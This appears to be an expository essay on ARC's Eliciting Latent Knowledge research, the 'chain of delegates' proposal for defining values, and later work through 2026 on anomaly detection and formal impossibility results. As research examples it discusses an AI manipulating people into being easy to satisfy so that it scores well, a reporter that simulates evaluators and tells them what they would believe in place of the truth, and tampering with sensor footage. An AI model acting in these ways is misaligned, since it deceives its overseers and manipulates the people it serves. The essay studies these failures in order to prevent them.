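Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements, the user would be equally content to see any of them, and M consults 1,000 versions of the user who each see a different one. The version who saw the marketer's choice then rates a world full of paperclips 10 out of 10, and the other 999 rate it 1. The average is 1.009, so M has no reason to help make paperclips, even if nobody detects the manipulation or understands how it works. If M had consulted only the version who will actually exist, the rating would have been 10.

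The answer depends on which advertisements M includes. In an online exchange, one participant explained that the alternatives were the other advertisements an AI had considered before choosing the one that worked. Another asked why averaging wouldn't also filter out a good argument that a friend happened to make. Arithmetically, it would. If only one conversation in 1,000 contains an argument that rightly changes the user's mind about how to treat animals, that argument affects the average as little as the advertisement does. The user could protect the argument by wanting the conversation beforehand, so that futures without it no longer look equally good.

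That is close to a suggestion from a participant in another discussion, a whitelist in which people decide in advance what they want to be influenced by. The participant conceded that this might be hard, because people's views develop through social life, where they also compete with one another. Averaging had seemed to remove the need to define manipulation, but the friend's argument brings that need back. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* treats distinguishing counselling from manipulation as an unsolved problem, and argues that even the ordinary human distinction is deeply incoherent.

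In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggested that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, roughly the question of what philosophy is and how to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad. AI-powered persuasion was one of several risks he listed, and he thought at least one of them would likely remain unless AI development paused for a long time, perhaps several decades.

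Groups face a further difficulty because their members have to talk to one another. A commenter on Christiano's 2021 essay about deliberation worried that Alice couldn't tell whether Bob, or an AI acting for him, was arguing in good faith. Small communities whose members trust each other could still think together, but might not be able to share their insights with anyone else. Christiano agreed that talking gives people a chance to compete, and that for groups the line between competition and deliberation isn't clear.

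### What an adversary could have done

To average over the advertisements the marketer could have chosen, M has to predict what each would have led to. The marketer must make the same predictions to choose one, so Christiano and colleagues hoped an equally sophisticated M could make them too. If M is unaware that an adversary exists, it can't defend anyone. They thought the most likely case was in between, where M is aware of an adversary and its general aims but can't work out which specific actions it considered. They hoped the rough reasoning M uses to predict the adversary's effect on the world would also let it roughly predict what would have happened otherwise. They called this "plausible but far from certain".

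There is also a problem with the question itself. When M chooses its own action, it already compares several and predicts what follows from each. But the marketer's goals may make M almost certain which advertisement the marketer will run. To suppose that the marketer runs a different one, someone has to decide what else changes. If the marketer's goals change too, the supposition describes a different adversary. If they stay the same, M needs an explanation for why a skilled marketer picked an advertisement that doesn't work. The same difficulty arises when M reasons about future copies of itself.

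Christiano and colleagues thought it "fairly plausible" that this would remain an open problem for indirect normativity even if someone solved narrow ELK. They hadn't seen another approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so they couldn't say whether existing work on counterfactuals would help. This is a substantial admission, because the appendix is meant to show that narrow answers might be enough, and indirect normativity could also need answers about what an adversary might have done.

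### When the normal case is the exception

Averaging also assumes most of the possible futures are healthy. Christiano and colleagues described a case in which they aren't. Suppose people need air of a certain composition and pressure, and a slight change does no immediate harm but slowly drives them crazy. By the time the effects are large, the people have become so unfamiliar that an outside observer can't tell something has gone wrong.

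Say M considers 1,000 atmospheres, and people stay sane in only ten of them. M averages over all 1,000, so its answer mostly reflects the opinions of people who have lost their minds. The ratings alone don't distinguish the ten sane groups, who have the conditions human reasoning needs, from the user who was attacked with the paperclip advertisement. In both cases, a few people in unusual conditions reached an unusual conclusion.

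Christiano and colleagues proposed using the average by default and letting arguments override it. One such argument is that a particular situation most resembles the environment to which people are adapted. M only has to select familiar conditions, or the closest match available, without working out why a different atmosphere would derange people. They explicitly ruled out favouring the future that would happen without intervention, since it might be full of adversaries manipulating people.

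The patch handles the atmosphere well, because it is clear what people have been breathing. It is harder to apply to a society full of AI advisers, which has no close historical match. The patch also gives an attacker a reason to work through familiar channels. A manipulator who works through an old friend leaves the user in conditions much like those in which people have always formed opinions, so M might give that future extra weight.

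Where M is unsure, Christiano and colleagues suggested that it act conservatively, for example by shielding people from some changes or agreeing with other AIs to introduce them slowly. They expected fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because no intelligent opponent is choosing the atmosphere. They saw this as a problem humanity will face whenever technology quickly changes people's surroundings, rather than a problem with alignment itself.

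### Pleasing people instead of serving them

M itself might manipulate people. It is supposed to gather flexible influence, and future people are well placed to judge whether it succeeded. But making money in a competitive economy is hard, and it may be easier to change those people so that they would be happy with any outcome.

In an invented example, M chooses between two plans. Under Earn, M gathers 30 units of resources, and the people living in that future rate the result 7 out of 10. Under Charm, M gathers 3 units and works on making people easy to satisfy, and they rate the result 9. If M goes by the ratings of the people in each future, it picks Charm.

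Christiano and colleagues proposed a remedy called decoupled evaluation, in which people judge a possible future they don't live in. They described it as a special case of an idea Everitt proposed in 2018 for reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. A person from some third future asks M what happens under Earn and under Charm, much as the SmartVault's owners examine a predicted video and ask questions about it. This judge might rate Earn 7 and Charm 2. M can't raise the 2 by making the people in the Charm future more contented, because the judge never meets them.

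The judge still needs honest answers from M, which ELK is supposed to provide. The judge may also have different preferences from everyone living in the future being evaluated. Suppose its inhabitants decide, after careful thought, to live in small religious communities, and the judge finds this dreary. A low rating might mean that M manipulated them, or only that the judge has different tastes. The chain was meant to defer to later people because they would understand more than we do, and decoupling takes away some of their authority over their own world. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the difference in preferences was a serious complication, but thought the basic idea could probably work.

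### Would the delegates tell the AI what it needs to know?

Replying to the reader who doubted that M could predict people in improbable futures, Christiano gave other reasons for staying with delegates much like the people who will actually exist. Very alien people might behave strangely, and M would find it harder to satisfy them by simple, deferential means. He added that M would reason very abstractly even about familiar people, without predicting any of their statements in detail. Decoupled evaluation and averaging are both in tension with his restriction, since they have M consult people from futures that it won't bring about.

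Christiano's plan for learning what H_limit wants also depends on keeping the delegates ignorant. If M can't give them what they ask for, it goes back and considers a different early action. The delegates don't know that this is about to happen and never judge their situation as a whole. He also thinks they couldn't have foreseen the problem, since people who understood that their AI was failing to gather resources would never have chosen that course.

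Delegates are supposed to become wiser, and as they do, they may realize that something in their past went badly. Christiano and colleagues wanted M to use such regrets. Their example was a delegate whose AI has no way to get them food for the night, and who wishes the AI had decided differently earlier. But delegates may hide their regrets because they fear that revealing them would undo their own world.

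Christiano thought that if people regret something about their own early deliberation, that is a problem for basically any approach. He thought the problem was more specific to his own approach if people dislike something the AI did early on but claim to be happy because they don't want to undo their world.

He also saw that the habit could spread. People might look for signs that a possible future was theirs and prefer it for that reason alone. In the earlier choice between Guard and Build, only Build gathers extra resources. If everyone in the Guard world rates Guard 10 and Build 3, and everyone in the Build world does the reverse, the ratings no longer show which action left people better off. M then has no reason to prefer Build. Christiano did not think anyone could restore that incentive without giving up the decoupling that stops M from manipulating people.

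He conceded that it wasn't clear how to handle the problem, but argued that many other ways of defining values suffer from it more. For instance, the overseers in any form of decoupled reinforcement learning could rate their own world far above the alternatives. He thought that proposals that avoid indirect normativity seemed to escape such problems only by being very vague about what "values" means.

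## What became of the proposal, 2022 to 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped to return to the appendix's topic "in much more detail in future articles". LessWrong's index of posts on ELK, which runs to May 2025, lists ARC's contest announcements, several essays by Christiano and posts by dozens of other people, but none of the titles mentions indirect normativity or a chain of delegates. ARC worked mainly on ELK itself, and Christiano returned to the question of ELK's purpose when a reader asked.

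### Overseers instead of a chain

In December 2022, LessWrong user jacquesthibs asked how ARC would use a worst-case solution to ELK, meaning a training method that produces honest answers no matter how the AI works internally. The user guessed that it would support iterated amplification, in which people with AI help build hard judgments out of easier ones, and that this would lead to automated alignment research.

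Christiano answered that ARC hoped to train AI systems on the question "How much do we like the actions proposed by this system?" If the overseers had all the information the model had, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people rate an AI's outputs and training favours the ones they rate highly. ARC wanted ELK for cases where the model has information about an action's consequences that the overseers lack.

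Someone else in the thread answered by quoting the appendix's chain. In the chain, M acts on a forecast of what H_limit would like, whereas in Christiano's answer, people alive now question the AI and decide for themselves. This removes one of the appendix's more doubtful requirements, that M forecast a long series of delegates, but it leaves the overseers more to work out. In the earlier example, the chain favours Build over Guard because H_limit will probably want 30 units of resources. Present-day overseers have to see for themselves that the resources will be useful and prefer Build for that reason.

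"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (Christiano et al., 2021) summarizes the scoring rule in its main text as "make sure humans are safe, preserve option value, and ultimately defer to future humans". Overseers could probably apply this rule without the delegation chain. The wetland is a harder case because if nobody today sees what is valuable about it, overseers have no reason to ask about it. The chain at least gives M a reason to guess what later people will care about.

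Another participant thought the answer depended on how ambitious ELK is. If a fact counts as reported only once the person has correctly understood it, ELK solves most of the problem of producing good feedback, and a method as simple as RLHF can handle the rest. Under ARC's narrow version, overseers have to do more to produce good feedback themselves.

One reader worried about desires that people have but wish they didn't. The reader also noted that some people sincerely want to hurt others to get ahead, and that each of them might have an AI to help. Christiano replied that he would be happy if AI gave people the time and safety to figure out what they want while preserving their options. He didn't want AI to replace people's own decisions about how to reflect, and he wanted them to choose when AI enters the process, without having to deploy it early to stay competitive. Every proposal he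 had seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation seemed "really bad" to him. His reply restates the appendix's second assumption, but it does little to address the reader's worry, because someone who wants to hurt a rival may still want to after taking time to reflect.

### The contest and the forecasts

Christiano and colleagues hoped that 2022 would bring them much closer to solving ELK, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult. They disagreed about the odds, with Christiano giving about a 50% chance that worst-case ELK is solvable and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture. They had first thought that the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their methods could handle the simplest version of that problem, and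 they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

The Alignment Research Center asked the public for ideas and received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

Some prize entries proposed penalizing reporters that help predict human behaviour. A human simulator should help because it contains a model of people, while a direct translator shouldn't. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) gives a counterexample, a simulator so scrambled that it does badly on the prediction tasks. Unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so the penalty wouldn't apply.

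By the end of 2022, ARC had no solution, but it had a new approach built around an open problem in its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which ARC then described as central to its work on ELK. It is debatable whether this counts as the major progress Christiano had in mind, since it changed what ARC worked on but didn't show whether ELK can be solved. A 25% forecast would have been reasonable either way. His 50% forecast is still unsettled in 2026.

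### From honest answers to explanations

In November 2022 Christiano described a different approach to ELK, called mechanistic anomaly detection. In the SmartVault example, developers would look for an explanation of why the predicted footage shows a diamond in ordinary cases, when the diamond is really there. If a new plan also led to predicted footage of a diamond, they would check whether the same explanation accounted for it. If it didn't, something unusual would be producing the picture, and they could reject the plan without knowing what.

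This suits narrow elicitation well, since people mainly want to distinguish the normal explanation from any other. It would help a user check that tomorrow's version of them looks well fed because they ate, but it would not by itself enable M to work out what a delegate many steps later would say.

The approach needs explanations that a computer can find and use. The Alignment Research Center has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, with formal verification, which proves that a program has some property. The 2022 paper was about arguments that are weaker than proofs and that treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. One of its methods, cumulant propagation, passes an approximate probability distribution through a network without running the network on any particular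 input.

David Matolcsi worked on this theory at ARC for a little more than a year and ended up sceptical of it. His three-post series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) covers finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating the probability of rare events. Part of his objection is that some things inside a neural network have no deeper explanation and shouldn't need one. He argued that once researchers accept this, it is unclear which patterns they may treat as brute regularities and which they still have to explain.

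In anomaly detection, if the developers accept without further explanation that a certain kind of footage shows a diamond, tampering that produces the same kind of footage may fit the "explanation" as well as genuine footage does. But if they insist on explaining everything, they may never finish.

ARC recommended the posts to its own readers. One of its researchers thought they described the big-picture plan well but said the best case for the research didn't come from that plan. In 2026 a commenter who had returned to ARC wrote under Matolcsi's first post that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of his questions. The commenter said these answers were bolder and easier to prove wrong, which would help ARC succeed or fail faster, but didn't promise that Matolcsi would find them comforting.

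*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), credits most of that year's progress to a new, more concrete goal, which is to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. The goal rests on a belief that ARC calls the matching sampling principle, which is roughly that a method that works from the network's structure should be able to do at least as well as sampling.

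The safety benefit is clearest for rare failures. Suppose a network does something terrible on one input in a million. A developer who tries 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, so they will usually estimate the risk as zero. A method that works from the network's structure might find the risk without encountering a bad input.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons (a basic type of neural network) with randomly chosen weights. The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, a method from 2022, with new details that ARC found only after it adopted the goal of outperforming sampling. ARC has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its estimates for these networks.

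A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. *Competing with sampling* also discusses some progress on trained networks, but only ones with two layers. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director still described the aim as finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and using them to detect and address misalignment, and called it "an ambitious bet".

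### A formal version of the problem

The 2021 report did not formally define what it means for an AI to know something. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gave a formal definition using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what affects what. Some nodes represent facts about the world, others the AI's decisions, and others the score that training is meant to increase.

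In the first example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same reports. Nobody measured sunshine, so it is latent for the developers, and the training score can't depend on it directly. The AI may still be able to infer it from the other measurements.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable, and truthful if that value is correct. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their mistakes. If an AI is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answer is also the truthful one, so developers who can check its answers can reward honesty by rewarding correct answers.

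The problem arises when evaluators can't check an answer. Friedl and colleagues imagined an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI could learn either to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would think. The two policies get the same score in training and differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. They correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator, although Friedl and colleagues call the second an evaluation simulator because the evaluator need not be human.

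They proved two theorems about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator. ("Robustly capable" means that it adopts the best policy for its training score however the environment changes.)
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy may still produce the simulator, provided the strategy is indifferent between AIs that are robustly capable on the training cases.

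The first theorem makes errors in the training data look very dangerous. Christiano and colleagues had suggested ways to reduce them, such as penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, and training an AI critic to point out how that person might be wrong. They thought training could tolerate a small enough error rate, for instance one well below 1 in 10,000 if the honest reporter needs 10,000 examples. The theorem assumes an optimal AI, so even a small predictable error matters, but a real training run may never pick up a very rare one.

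The second theorem is closer to the problem ARC had been working on, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies to strategies that don't favor either of two AIs that do equally well in training. ARC's methods of 2021 were attempts to favor one, for example by penalizing reporters that take longer to compute their answers. The theorem also doesn't rule out ARC's later work on explanations, which looks inside the network, and it doesn't show that training will produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues knew optimists who expected ordinary training on easy questions to generalize honestly in practice. These optimists can accept the theorem, as long as they don't claim a guarantee.

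Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. ARC had found that much of the difficulty arises when they don't. In one of its examples, people think about where the diamond is, but the predictor records what is at each point in space, so the reporter has to translate between the two. In a discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, someone speaking for ARC said they wanted correct answers about diamonds however alien the world became. Because the 2026 theorems assume shared variables, they show that honesty is hard to guarantee even when no translation is needed.

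### Could it answer the chain's questions?

The chain relies on M's answers about what people would say under plans it may never carry out. Friedl and colleagues restrict questions to the value of a named variable in the environment, though they mention questions about causal structure as a possible extension. Their diagrams can represent interventions, which change how some part of the world behaves, but the AI isn't asked what would follow from them. A designer could perhaps add a separate variable for what the user would say under each plan, but would then need one for every delegate in every future M is considering.

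Some of the theorems also assume that the AI's decision affects nothing in its environment except its own score. That is reasonable for a weather reporter, but M's questions are about the consequences of its own actions. The result that honest and truthful answers coincide therefore doesn't directly apply to M, and neither does the first theorem about simulators. The second theorem doesn't need this assumption.

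Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty causes another problem for the chain. Suppose one plan carries a 10% risk that the user will be dead tomorrow and another carries no risk. Asked whether the user will be alive, an honest system would answer yes under both plans, because that is the most probable value. To choose between the two delegates, the user needs the probabilities. Friedl and colleagues chose single answers because these are conceptually simpler and because today's language models mostly make plain assertions. But the chain works with distributions over people, so it couldn't use single answers alone.

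Experiments on elicitation have mostly dealt with more immediate facts. Friedl and colleagues cite benchmarks for detecting tampered measurements and methods intended to read a language model's beliefs from its internal activity, and they call for more tests on models that developers have deliberately given hidden knowledge. Experimenters can grade the answers in such tests because they know the hidden fact, but nobody can grade an answer about what a particular person would have said under a plan that the AI never carried out.

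A randomized trial could check part of this. An AI could forecast what 1,000 users would think of their situation a week later under each of two plans. Experimenters could then randomly assign half the users to each plan and compare their average opinions with the forecasts. This would test how accurate the forecasts are on average for the first link of the chain, but only for plans harmless enough to try on people. It wouldn't test forecasts about individual users or about delegates who come after decades of further reflection.
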